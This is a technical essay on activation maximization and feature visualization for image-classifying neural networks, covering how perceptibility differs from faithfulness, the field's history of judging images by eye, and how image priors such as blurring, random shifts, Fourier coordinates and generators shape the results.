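# Perceptibility as a criterion for judging visual explanations of neural networks

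## Activation maximization and what it means for its images to succeed

Activation maximization is a method for studying what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. A program searches for an input, usually an image, that makes the chosen part respond as strongly as possible, and a person then looks at the result. Researchers call the resulting image a feature visualization. If it shows feathers, the obvious interpretation is that this part detects feathers. Researchers have usually counted these images as successes when someone could recognize something in them. This test is odd because it concerns the picture and the viewer but leaves out the network. A part of the network that has little to do with feathers may still produce a clear picture of them, and an image may be accurate even if nobody sees anything in it.

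In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) trace the idea behind activation maximization to neuroscience experiments in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly for edges at certain orientations, and neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one picture after another, but a researcher can read every connection in an artificial network and so calculate which change to a picture will raise a neuron's response. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced this calculation in 2009 as activation maximization.

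### Units and their activations

For a computer, a colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel. A network passes the list through a series of layers, and each layer computes a new list from the one before. A unit is whatever part of this machinery a researcher wants to explain, and its activation is the number it gives for a particular image. The simplest unit is a single neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

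$$u(x) = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, which then stay fixed. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image, so it produces a grid of activations. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) averaged this grid to get one number.

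An output class, such as "bell pepper", can be a unit too, and the choice of which of its values to maximize affects what people will see. The network computes a raw score for each class, then weighs it against the scores of all other classes to get a probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better-looking images by maximizing the raw score, possibly because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of competing classes.

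### The search, step by step

Write $s(x)$ for the activation of the unit on image $x$. The method looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} s(x),$$

the image at which $s$ is largest. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a program cannot simply try the possibilities. It starts instead from random pixel values, which look like television static, and runs them through the network. Then it computes the gradient: for every one of those numbers, how much the activation would rise if the number rose slightly. It shifts all the pixels a small step in the direction that the gradient gives,

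$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial s(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step, and repeats the calculation on the new image. The program stops when the activation passes a chosen threshold or after a fixed number of steps; Olah and colleagues used 2,560. Training a network relies on the same kind of gradient calculation, but training changes the weights and activation maximization changes the pixels.

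The procedure is easy to follow for a unit that only computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Its gradient is $w$ for every image, so each step adds more of the same pattern, and the static gradually turns into a picture of the weights, bright where they are positive and dark where they are negative. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the search climbs to a nearby peak that may not be the highest.

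The formula has no term for whether people can recognize the image. When Nguyen and colleagues used it alone to maximize the "bell pepper" output of a network called CaffeNet, they got a fine-grained pattern that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would. Most practical versions therefore add an image prior, meaning any preference for some images over others, such as a penalty on roughness or a generator that produces photograph-like images. The core method has barely changed since 2009. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) presents the same maximization and update.

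### Dataset examples and heatmaps

A simpler way to find images that activate a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, sort them by activation and look at the top few, often the top nine. These dataset examples are real photographs, and they are the natural baseline for any synthetic image. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture alone does not reveal whether the bird or the branch was responsible. Olah and colleagues see the main advantage of activation maximization as separating what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. If a branch contributes nothing to the activation, the gradient does not push the image toward including one.

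One advantage of photographs is their variety. A collection contains images that activate the unit strongly, moderately and hardly at all, while the search usually returns one extreme example. Borowski and colleagues mention the worry that such an example leaves out features that raise the unit's activation to, say, 70% of its maximum.

Unlike a feature visualization, a heatmap starts from a given image and colours each region by how much it contributed to the activation. For the photograph of the bird, it might highlight the branch. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, describe heatmaps as showing "where" and feature visualizations as showing "what". A heatmap locates the evidence in one picture but doesn't show what about the branch mattered, which could be its colour, its texture or its being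 a branch at all. A feature visualization is about the unit in general rather than any particular photograph. The two can be used together. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) gave participants a synthetic image, nine highly activating photographs and a heatmap for each photograph, all for the same unit.

### Why one unit may respond to several things

Olah and colleagues found a unit in the network GoogLeNet that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. It differs from a unit that responds to several forms of one idea, like the CaffeNet unit that Nguyen and colleagues describe, which fired for both human and lion faces. In either case, a single image may be incomplete. A picture of a cat would correctly show part of what the GoogLeNet unit responds to, but a viewer would not guess from it that the unit also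 responds to cars.

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. If each neuron stood for one concept, a layer with 768 neurons could represent only 768 concepts. It can represent more if each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activations across many neurons, but the directions then overlap. If the mixtures for "cat" and "car" both include strong activation of the same neuron, that neuron will fire for both.

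A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an auxiliary network that tries to recover the directions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe its two halves. An encoder turns the layer's activations $e$ into a longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero. A decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$e \approx \sum_{k} z_k \, d_k + b$$

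Each $d_k$ is one direction in the layer, and $z_k$ is how much of it is present in the image. Training favours accurate reconstruction from few non-zero entries, which pushes the autoencoder to separate overlapping concepts. For most of the models they studied, Colin and colleagues trained autoencoders with 7,680 directions, ten for each of the layer's dimensions, and let at most 38 be active for any one image patch. Each direction is an SAE feature, and activation maximization can be applied to it by using $z_k$ as $s(x)$ instead of a neuron's output.

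An SAE feature is meant to represent one concept, but whether it does has to be tested. Chiaburu and colleagues stress that having many features, few of them active at once, and nearly perpendicular directions does not guarantee that any direction matches a human concept. A blurred or baffling visualization of an SAE feature may therefore mean that the search for an image went wrong, or that the feature matches no human concept.

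### Seeing, naming and predicting

Perceptibility is the degree to which people can see and recognize what an explanation shows. Tjoa and Guan (2019), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, classify activation maximization under "perceptive interpretability", their term for explanations that a person can perceive directly. But perceptibility covers at least three abilities.

The most basic requirement for an image to succeed is that people can see the pattern at all. A network may easily detect a texture that is too faint or too fine for human eyes. Borowski and colleagues raise the possibility that the features a network depends on are of this kind. They cite adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that they look unchanged to a person, although the network gives them an entirely different label.

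A viewer who sees a pattern may still be unable to name it. Colin and colleagues tested this by asking people to describe units in their own words. They scored how much different people's descriptions agreed and how well each description fitted the photographs that activated the unit. They also recorded confidence, which was a poor guide to agreement. Participants were most confident about the features of the model DINOv2, but their descriptions of those features agreed less than for any other model in the study.

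Predicting means using the image to judge how the unit will respond to new pictures, such as which of two photographs will activate it more, or where in a photograph the activation will be highest. This does not strictly require a name for the feature, since someone can learn to spot a certain kind of curved, woolly edge without having a word for it. Colin and colleagues note that some features are hard to describe even though their location is predictable, and that others are easy to name but hard to locate.

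A visualization is perceptible if it gives viewers a clear expectation about what a unit responds to, even if that expectation is inaccurate. A viewer who sees a doughnut will expect the unit to fire for doughnuts, but it may not. A forced-choice experiment, in which participants must pick one of two or more images, measures perceptibility and accuracy together. Participants who choose badly may have been unable to read the visualization, or they may have read it well and been misled.

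Realism, the degree to which an image resembles a natural photograph, is distinct from all of these abilities. A child's drawing of a cat is unrealistic, but people can still see it, name it and use it to pick out cats. Most people could not say what a sharp photograph of lichen under a microscope shows, even though it is realistic. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in the discussion of *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, but in their mathematics they measure interpretability by how close a set of images stays to the distribution of natural images, which is a measure of realism. They defend this measure as an approximation because people can inspect natural images directly, and they concede that it may miss evidence that the model relies on but that does not look natural.

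### What researchers mean by faithfulness

Broadly, an explanation is faithful to the degree that it correctly shows what the unit responds to on the inputs of interest. Authors choose different ways to measure this, often without mentioning the choice.

Zhou and colleagues call a set of images faithful when it activates the unit strongly, which they write as a minimum level for the average of $s(x)$. This requirement is easy to check, but activation maximization meets it almost automatically because it searches for strong activation, so meeting it shows little more than that the search worked. The requirement also doesn't track what people see. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model of brain responses. Repeated searches for images that activate the brain's face-selective area all produced face-like images, but the image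 with the clearest face did not have the highest activation.

A stricter requirement is that the network process the image as it processes natural images. A synthetic image and a photograph can activate the same unit through quite different units in earlier layers, and the synthetic image then shows a path through the network that photographs never use. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by comparing the activations that a visualization of, say, the "cat" output causes in every layer with those that cat photographs cause. The similarity between two cat photographs is the best attainable result, and the similarity between a cat photograph and a photograph of something else is the baseline for unrelated images. The paper presents passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualization, since one that passes may still mislead.

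Another criterion in the same paper is whether a visualization supports correct predictions about new images. If it conveys what the unit responds to, someone who has it should be able to estimate $s(x)$ for a new image $x$, or at least tell whether $s(x)$ will be closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum. The paper's formal treatment allows any prediction rule, human or not, so one can test whether the visualization contains the information separately from whether people can extract it.

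Other papers use "faithful" differently. Fel and colleagues call a visualization faithful when it depends only on the network under study, and not on a separately trained image generator. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) connects faithfulness with leaving out whatever is irrelevant to the unit, such as the grass that tends to surround an animal when the unit responds only to its ear. These differences can reverse a verdict on the same image. The noise that the bare search produces is faithful by the standard of strong activation, and also in Fel and colleagues' sense, because only the network shaped it. But it is close to useless as a guide to how the unit treats photographs. So a claim that one method is "more faithful" than another means little unless we know which quantity was measured.

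### Four combinations

Perceptibility and faithfulness can vary independently, as four invented units illustrate. The inputs of interest are ordinary photographs, and the standard of faithfulness is correct prediction.

Suppose a unit responds to black and white stripes on any object, and its visualization shows bold stripes. The image is perceptible and faithful, since people say "stripes" and correctly expect the unit to fire for zebras, barcodes and pedestrian crossings.

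Another unit responds to snow. The search uses an image generator trained on photographs in which snow and sled dogs often appear together, and it returns a husky in a snowy field. The image activates the unit strongly. People say "husky" and expect the unit to respond to a husky on a lawn, but it does not. The image is perceptible but unfaithful, and nobody could discover this by looking at it.

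One unit responds to a faint grid that one camera's compression software leaves in pictures. The visualization reproduces the grid at its true strength, but people see a plain grey square. A program that measures the grid could use this image to predict the unit's activation on any photograph, so the image is faithful but imperceptible. Raising the contrast might make the grid visible, but the pattern would then be much stronger than any the unit receives in practice.

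The last unit responds to strawberries, but a search with no added constraints returns coloured static. People see nothing in it, and neither a person nor a program could infer from it that the unit responds to strawberries. As an explanation of how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, the image is imperceptible and unfaithful. An engineer concerned about doctored inputs might judge it differently, because the static is a real example of an input that activates the unit.

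## Judgement by eye: how recognizable images became the measure of success

Recognizability gradually became the standard for judging feature visualizations through papers published between 2009 and 2017. Researchers looked at the images each procedure produced, kept the procedures that gave clearer ones, and published some of the images. The earliest of these papers relied on recognition the least.

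### Early checks

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wanted "qualitative interpretations" of units beyond a network's first layer. For first-layer units, a picture of the weights is enough, and it often shows an edge or a pen stroke. They hoped to get comparable pictures for deeper layers. Their small networks worked on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on patches of nature photographs that, at 12 by 12 pixels, were too small to show a recognizable animal.

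They reported that the patterns for third-layer units "look interpretable and quite complex", but they also had other checks. They ran the search from nine random starting images per unit, and most runs ended in roughly the same pattern with similar activation. They also fed each unit's pattern back into the network and recorded how all the other units responded. Most patterns were specific to their own unit, and this result does not depend on whether a person can recognize what the patterns show.

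One of the two types of network that Erhan and colleagues studied could generate images itself, and those it generated with a given unit switched on looked like training examples. Activation maximization produced something more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues suggested that these less realistic pictures might be more accurate, since the generated images also reflected all the other units involved. Taste still played a part in their work, as they tried restricting the pixels to the range found in real digit images and gave this up because it "produced worse results", without saying by what measure.

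Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved the method to units that have names. Their network sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes, and they made an image for the output of a class. A hidden unit comes with no correct answer, but anyone can ask whether the image for the "fox" output looks like a fox. They searched for the image $I$ that maximizes

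$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2,$$

where $S_c$ is the raw score of class $c$ and the second term penalizes large pixel values. They claimed "understandable visualisations" and supported the claim with a figure showing several classes. When they maximized the class probability instead, the results were "not visually prominent", and they took this as confirmation that the raw score was the better target.

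The same paper introduced a heatmap method and measured its success in a competition for locating objects in photographs, where it had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. This error could be calculated because the competition provided the true positions of the objects. The researchers and their readers could judge the class images only by eye.

### Unrecognizable images, classified with confidence

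Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that a network assigned to a class with 99.99% confidence, although people could not see anything of that class in them. They tested LeNet, a network for handwritten digits, and AlexNet, a network for ImageNet photographs. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which stores the image that has received the highest confidence for each class, randomly alters one of these images, and keeps the altered version for any class in which it scores higher than the stored image.

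In one version of the experiment, the program altered pixels independently, and in another it altered a small network that draws the picture and tends to produce symmetry and repetition. There was reason to expect recognizable images from the drawing network, because people had used the same kind of network on PicBreeder, a website where visitors choose which pictures to breed, to produce pictures that both humans and AlexNet could identify. The three authors write that they "had hoped the resultant images would be recognizable".

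For digits, every run reached 99.99% confidence within 50 generations, and the images looked like static or abstract strokes. For ImageNet, evolving each pixel independently gave a median confidence of only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes still reached 99%. Images from the drawing network had a median confidence of 88%, similar to AlexNet's median of 87% on photographs that it classifies correctly. Following the gradient, as in activation maximization, also produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence.

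One can read these images as failed visualizations. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a classifier only has to separate the classes from one another. The region of possible images that it assigns to "starfish" may be far larger than the region that starfish photographs occupy, so a search for high confidence can end up deep inside the larger region but far from any starfish photograph. The resulting image is a poor guide to how the network recognizes starfish in photographs.

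The unrecognizable images in "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled: High Confidence Predictions for Unrecognizable Images" can also be read as accurate pictures of what the networks had learned. The starfish image contained the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the baseball image had red stitching on white, and images for the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars. A network can tell classes apart by such features without needing the whole object. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The paper infers that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. Some of the images also transferred between networks. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, compared with about 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.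 The paper itself offers the procedure as "a novel technique to visualize the features learned by DNNs" (deep neural networks).

In one experiment, they retrained AlexNet with 9,000 of the evolved images in an extra class. Evolution then reached a median confidence of only 11.7%, while the error on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The network could apparently classify photographs just as well without its strong response to these images, but this doesn't show that the images are irrelevant to photographs. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures into the extra class, so it had probably learned to spot the drawing style and may still have used orange and blue to identify starfish.

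The two readings are compatible because they concern different inputs. The starfish image does little to explain how the network handles photographs, but an intruder might show an image like it to a security camera, a risk the paper raises.

### The turn to stronger priors

The same three researchers, with two others, soon came to think the problem lay in the search. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) described the output of earlier searches as a collection of "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns, and familiar motifs with no overall structure. They proposed that the image priors in those searches "may simply have been too weak". They kept the penalty on large pixel values and added blurring and two ways of blanking out pixels that matter little.

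To decide how strongly to apply each prior, the researchers generated images with 300 random combinations of settings, reviewed them, and chose four combinations that complemented each other. They could not have chosen by activation, since stronger priors tend to lower it, as the fooling experiments had already shown. They judged success by whether a viewer could guess the class from a set of images, and reported that this was possible "in nearly every case". They did not report how many guesses were correct or who made them.

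The improvement over the fooling images came from a change of target as well as from priors. The earlier gradient search had maximized the class probability, while the new one maximized the raw score, which Simonyan and colleagues had already found to give clearer pictures. A supplement to the fooling paper shows that even with the class probability as the target, adding penalties and blurring produced more recognizable images, at somewhat lower confidence.

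By 2017 researchers had largely stopped treating the unrecognizable images as candidates for explanation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues call the output of an unconstrained search a kind of "optical illusion" and its fine patterns a kind of cheating. They say useful visualizations require some prior, and they present the field's history largely as a sequence of priors, from Erhan's minimal constraint through blurring and small random shifts in 2015 to image generators in 2016. They also judged their own refinements by eye, writing that the new images "seem a lot better" but conceding that the number of adjustable settings makes a fair comparison hard.

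Olah and colleagues call the patterns cheating because they activate neurons in ways that do not occur in real life, but they do not measure this. They partly attribute the patterns to operations inside the network that shrink the grid of activations and create a checkerboard in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively proposed another partial explanation. In the first layer, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90 on photographs, while the five for the finest edges averaged 5.4. To use both, later layers would need larger weights on the fine-edge filters, which would make the gradient favour fine detail.

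If the second hypothesis is correct, fine patterns are hard to dismiss altogether. The weights would be large because fine detail in photographs matters to the network. The search would be exaggerating a real sensitivity, and a prior that suppresses fine patterns would remove evidence of that sensitivity along with the noise.

### Interpretability taken as obvious

In their 2019 survey, Tjoa and Guan place activation maximization under perceptive interpretability and write that people will often consider such explanations obvious. Their example is a program that classifies a picture as a cat and highlights the patch showing the cat. They add that the patch may not be enough, because the network remains a black box and may have relied on the background. They also note that incorrect visual evidence sometimes gives no useful clue about how to fix the mistake.

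According to the survey, activation maximization depends on people looking directly at the optimized images. The quality of these images is not evaluated, but coherent parts in them do show some organization of information in the network. A table in the survey lists which methods researchers had tested on human subjects to see whether people could interpret them. None of the five entries under optimizing activations, which include Olah and colleagues' article, has a human study, but LIME and Grad-CAM, two well-known methods that highlight regions of an image, do.

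The table is evidence of a habit in the field, but it doesn't show whether the images are readable. Tjoa and Guan say that the list is not exhaustive and that assuming a method to be interpretable is not necessarily wrong. They suggest that human tests may be unnecessary for a model built on accepted knowledge of its subject. That exemption hardly applies to an image of a hidden unit, since nobody knows beforehand what the unit does. The table also predates studies that tested feature visualizations with human participants, including one by Colin and colleagues in 2026.

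### What recognition is evidence for

The simplest argument for the criterion is that people have to be able to read an explanation for it to explain anything. Erhan and colleagues assumed from the start that the inputs they displayed would be "meaningful for humans". But a legible picture can still be wrong, like the husky produced for the invented snow unit. And although legibility is usually necessary, researchers learned a good deal from the fooling images without recognizing them, because they also had the network's confidence scores.

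Tjoa and Guan's remark about coherent parts contains a better argument, which has some support from 2015 results. In images 227 pixels wide, Yosinski and colleagues found beetles with structure spanning more than 100 pixels. The search had started from a random image, and the slight blur applied to it ties each pixel only to its close neighbours, with no information about where a beetle's legs go. The long-range structure therefore almost certainly came from the network. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that a classifier stores more than the minimum needed to separate classes, and that what it stores includes a jaguar's spots and, to some extent, its four legs.

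This inference works because the priors were too simple to supply a beetle. A coherent beetle is much weaker evidence when the image comes from a generator trained on photographs. Even with simple priors, the image shows only that the network contains information about beetles. It does not show that the unit responds to beetles in photographs, or that it responds only to beetles.

The prior is easy to forget once an image looks good. Google Research's *Inceptionism*, a widely read blog post from 2015, presented images grown from random noise as "purely the result of the neural network". But Olah and colleagues' history credits the same work with introducing random shifts and a search at several image sizes, which both influence the resulting images. The post described what the technique offers more cautiously, as a "qualitative sense" of how abstract a layer's features are.

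### Tuning, selection and expectation

The most direct criticism of judging by eye comes from an essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems. The essay distinguishes two loops of adjustment. In the first, a program changes pixels until the activation is high. In the second, researchers change the program until they find the images intelligible. The essay compares the second loop to a psychologist trying one statistical analysis after another until a result becomes significant. Such a result does not test the hypothesis. By the same reasoning, a gallery of intelligible images cannot test whether a network's units are intelligible, because the researchers would have changed the settings if the images had looked like nonsense.

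The papers support this description. Simonyan and colleagues set aside the class probability because it produced less striking images, and Yosinski and colleagues chose their settings by looking at pictures. But this kind of tuning does not explain why different class outputs yield different images, each fitting its class. A setting such as blur strength is a single number that applies to every unit, so no choice of it can put a gorilla into the image for "gorilla" and a beetle into the image for "beetle".

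Tuning can hide some of what a unit responds to. If researchers reject every setting that lets fine patterns through, they exclude those patterns for all units, including any unit that really does rely on a fine pattern in photographs. The Explainable Intelligent Systems essay notes that nobody has conclusively ruled out such units. It does not recommend abandoning the method, and argues that exploration is a reasonable first step with a system this complicated, as long as readers remember that they are seeing the most intelligible facet of what a unit does.

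Choosing which images to show is a separate problem, and an easier one to fix. Yosinski and colleagues state that they "hand picked" the images in their main figure of hidden layers to show diversity and interpretability. They also published one image for every channel in the five convolutional layers, and nine for each on a website, so readers could look at the rest. Olah and colleagues also published visualizations of every channel in GoogLeNet, but their figure of random directions in a layer shows only directions they picked for being interpretable. They report that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons do. This claim rests on their experience, because a hand-picked figure cannot show how often directions seem interpretable.

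Publishing every image does not remove the effect of the viewer's expectations. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people who knew the class of a fooling image could sometimes make out features of that class, but that people without the label would not have recognized it. An author who checks images for the "starfish" output also knows the label in advance. For a hidden unit, the viewer has to supply the label, and nothing in the image will show whether it is a bad one.

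Olah and colleagues generated an image for one GoogLeNet unit that showed eyes and downward curves. They say a viewer might infer from it that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then ran the search for several images at once, with an added term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. The original image was easy to read, but it took more images and some real photographs to show that the reading was too narrow.

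Olah and colleagues also answer the objections in general this way. They accept that a genuine example can mislead by showing only one facet of a unit, and that some units respond to odd mixtures of things. They warn that their own remedy, asking for diverse images, can introduce irrelevant details such as eyes. They write that feature visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and want researchers to combine it with other tools. They clearly did not take the pictures at face value, but they don't say how often a recognizable image misleads. They also say that with the most photorealistic methods, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. A viewer who has only the finished image cannot separate the two.

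## How image priors make the result recognizable

An image prior enters the search as a second term in the formula. Instead of maximizing the activation alone, the program looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \big( s(x) - \lambda R(x) \big).$$

Here $R(x)$ is a penalty that is large for images the researcher considers implausible, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $\lambda = 0$, the search has no penalty and tends to return static. With a very large $\lambda$, it returns the image with the smallest penalty, which is the same for every unit. Simonyan and colleagues' 2013 formula is a special case of this one.

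### The penalty as a probability

One can turn any such penalty into a probability distribution over images,

$$p(x) \propto e^{-\lambda R(x)},$$

in which images with a small penalty are common and images with a large one are rare. Multiplying by $e^{s(x)}$ then gives extra weight to images that activate the unit strongly. The logarithm of the product is

$$\log\big(p(x)\, e^{s(x)}\big) = s(x) - \lambda R(x) + c,$$

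where $c$ is the same for every image. The logarithm is largest where the product is largest, so the image that wins the penalized search is the most probable image under the reweighted distribution. Zhou and colleagues describe activation maximization in these terms, as a search for a distribution's peak, and contrast it with drawing samples from a reweighted distribution of natural images.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues use this reading to compare methods. A penalty on squared pixel values amounts to assuming a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on the average image. Leaving out the penalty also assumes a distribution, a uniform one in which static is as likely as a photograph. That is a poor assumption for somebody who wants to learn about photographs.

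The survey also uses this framework to reconsider whether to maximize raw scores or class probabilities. Maximizing the logarithm of the class probability makes the objective the joint probability of the image and the class, with no arbitrary weighting. Earlier researchers had avoided class probabilities because the images looked worse. The survey suggests that this happened because the gradient of a probability contains the probability itself as a factor, which is close to zero for a random starting image, so the search barely moves. Taking the logarithm removes that factor. Maximizing the raw score for "hartebeest", by contrast, is likely to raise the score for "impala" as well, so the image may show what the two antelopes share instead of what distinguishes the hartebeest.

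### A unit with two pixels

A tiny example shows what a penalty can do to an explanation. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values $x_1$ and $x_2$ that count up or down from mid-grey, and a unit computes $s = 2x_1 - x_2$. It responds most when the left pixel is bright and the right one is dark. The search maximizes

$$2x_1 - x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

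The term with the squared pixel values keeps them moderate and has a fixed strength. The last term penalizes a difference between the neighbours, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. At the maximum both derivatives are zero:

$$2 - x_1 - \lambda(x_1 - x_2) = 0, \qquad -1 - x_2 + \lambda(x_1 - x_2) = 0.$$

Adding the equations gives $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ for every $\lambda$. Subtracting them gives $x_1 - x_2 = 3/(1 + 2\lambda)$. The smoothness penalty therefore reduces the contrast without changing the total brightness.

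| $\lambda$ | Left pixel | Right pixel | Contrast | Activation $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At $\lambda = 7$ a viewer sees two light pixels of almost the same shade and would probably guess that the unit responds to brightness. They would then expect two bright pixels, $(1, 1)$, to activate the unit more than one bright and one grey pixel, $(1, 0)$. But $(1, 1)$ gives an activation of 1 and $(1, 0)$ gives 2, because lightening the right pixel lowers the activation, even though the smoothed image shows that pixel as lighter than mid-grey.

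The smoothed image can still be informative. At $\lambda = 7$, the two penalties together correspond to a distribution of images in which neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.875. If real photographs followed this distribution, strong contrasts would be rare, and differences in brightness would account for about 62% of the variation in the unit's activation. The image $(0.6, 0.4)$ would also be the average of all photographs that activate the unit at 0.8. It would therefore be a good summary of what tends to be in the picture at that activation, but it would not explain the cause well, since the right pixel is light only because it usually resembles the left one.

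Olah and colleagues describe the same trade-off for real images in *Feature Visualization*. They place all methods on a spectrum from unconstrained search to dataset examples. Weak priors avoid misleading correlations but are less connected to how people use the network. Strong priors give more realistic images but reintroduce those correlations.

### Why the search needs a prior

As the fooling images showed, a search without a prior can end up far from any photograph. The network is trained on photographs, so a unit's response to such inputs does not affect its training performance. A prior keeps the search near images like those in the training set, as it should if the goal is to learn how the unit responds to photographs.

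Fel and colleagues mention that networks trained to resist adversarial examples produce fewer of the noisy patterns. The noise therefore depends partly on the network, and a prior that removes it also removes a visible sign of the network's vulnerability to such examples.

### Smoothness penalties and blurring

The simplest priors for full-sized images work as in the two-pixel example. One common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels over the whole image. Blurring has a similar effect without an explicit $R$. The program blurs the image a little with an operation $r$ and then takes the usual step:

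$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial s(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

Both methods suppress sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, which reduces the static but also weakens real edges and fine textures. Olah and colleagues report a slight improvement from a bilateral filter, which smooths an area without blurring its edges.

These priors add only smoothness, so a recognizable ostrich head must come from the network, as the beetles from 2015 did. But the colours remain unnatural, and the same fragments keep repeating. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, describe images with several ostrich heads and no bodies, or eyes without faces. They explain that each step of the search strengthens the ostrich parts already in the image and starts new ones elsewhere. Both changes raise the activation, and the gradient does not distinguish between them.

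The 2019 survey leaves open whether the repeated heads mean that the network has learned only heads. The repetition may instead come from changing pixels one at a time, because adding another fragment is an easier way to raise the activation than assembling a coherent bird. This kind of search could produce scattered heads even if the network had learned what a whole ostrich looks like.

To get fewer fragments, Nguyen and colleagues smooth the image heavily at the start, which tends to leave one blurry object in the middle. They then sharpen it while updating the central pixels more than the edges. The results look more like ImageNet photographs, which usually have one central object. But because the method builds in this arrangement, a visualization with a single bell pepper in the middle is weak evidence that the unit responds more strongly to one pepper than to five.

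### Random shifts and rotations

Another way to suppress static is to move the image slightly before every step. The program then looks for an image whose activation is high on average over many small movements $\tau$:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[s(\tau(x))\big].$$

Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, enlarged or shrank it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes work against any pattern that depends on exact alignment. A shift of one pixel hardly changes a dog's face, but it reverses a pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel, so the pattern may then lower the activation it had raised before.

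The shifts add no objects to the image, but using them assumes that small movements should not matter. That is sensible for a unit that detects dogs, but less so for one that responds to a precise alignment. According to Fel and colleagues, researchers commonly find that deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and for modern networks no number of them was enough to make the images readable.

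### Searching through waves instead of pixels

An image's Fourier representation describes it as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that repeat every two pixels. In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. The program in *Feature Visualization* adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, and scales them so that the broad ones grow faster. It also works with combinations of colours that vary independently of one another, which the researchers calculated from the training photographs.

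This change of coordinates doesn't rule out any image, and the peaks of $s(x)$ stay where they were. A fine pattern can still form if the gradient keeps pointing toward it. In the two-pixel example with $\lambda = 0$, the search would still reach the only peak, $(2, -1)$. But it would settle the overall brightness quickly and build up the contrast slowly, so a program that stopped early would return something like the smoothed image. For a deep network, $s(x)$ has many peaks, and the coordinates also influence which one the search climbs.

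Olah and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether their new coordinates only speed up the search or also act as a prior. An ordinary search keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is just slow. But when they switched off all the other priors, the coordinates still seemed to reduce the fine patterns.

The fine patterns return on newer networks. Fel and colleagues used this method on a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another. They made ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged the strengths of the waves in them. The fine waves carried much more energy than they do in photographs. Older networks such as VGG did not show this effect.

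### Learned generators

A stronger prior comes from a second network that has learned to produce images. In a method from 2016 called DGN-AM, which the Nguyen and colleagues survey describes, a generator $G$ turns a list of 4,096 numbers, the code $h$, into a picture. The program leaves the pixels alone and searches for a code:

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\; \big( s(G(h)) - \lambda R(h) \big).$$

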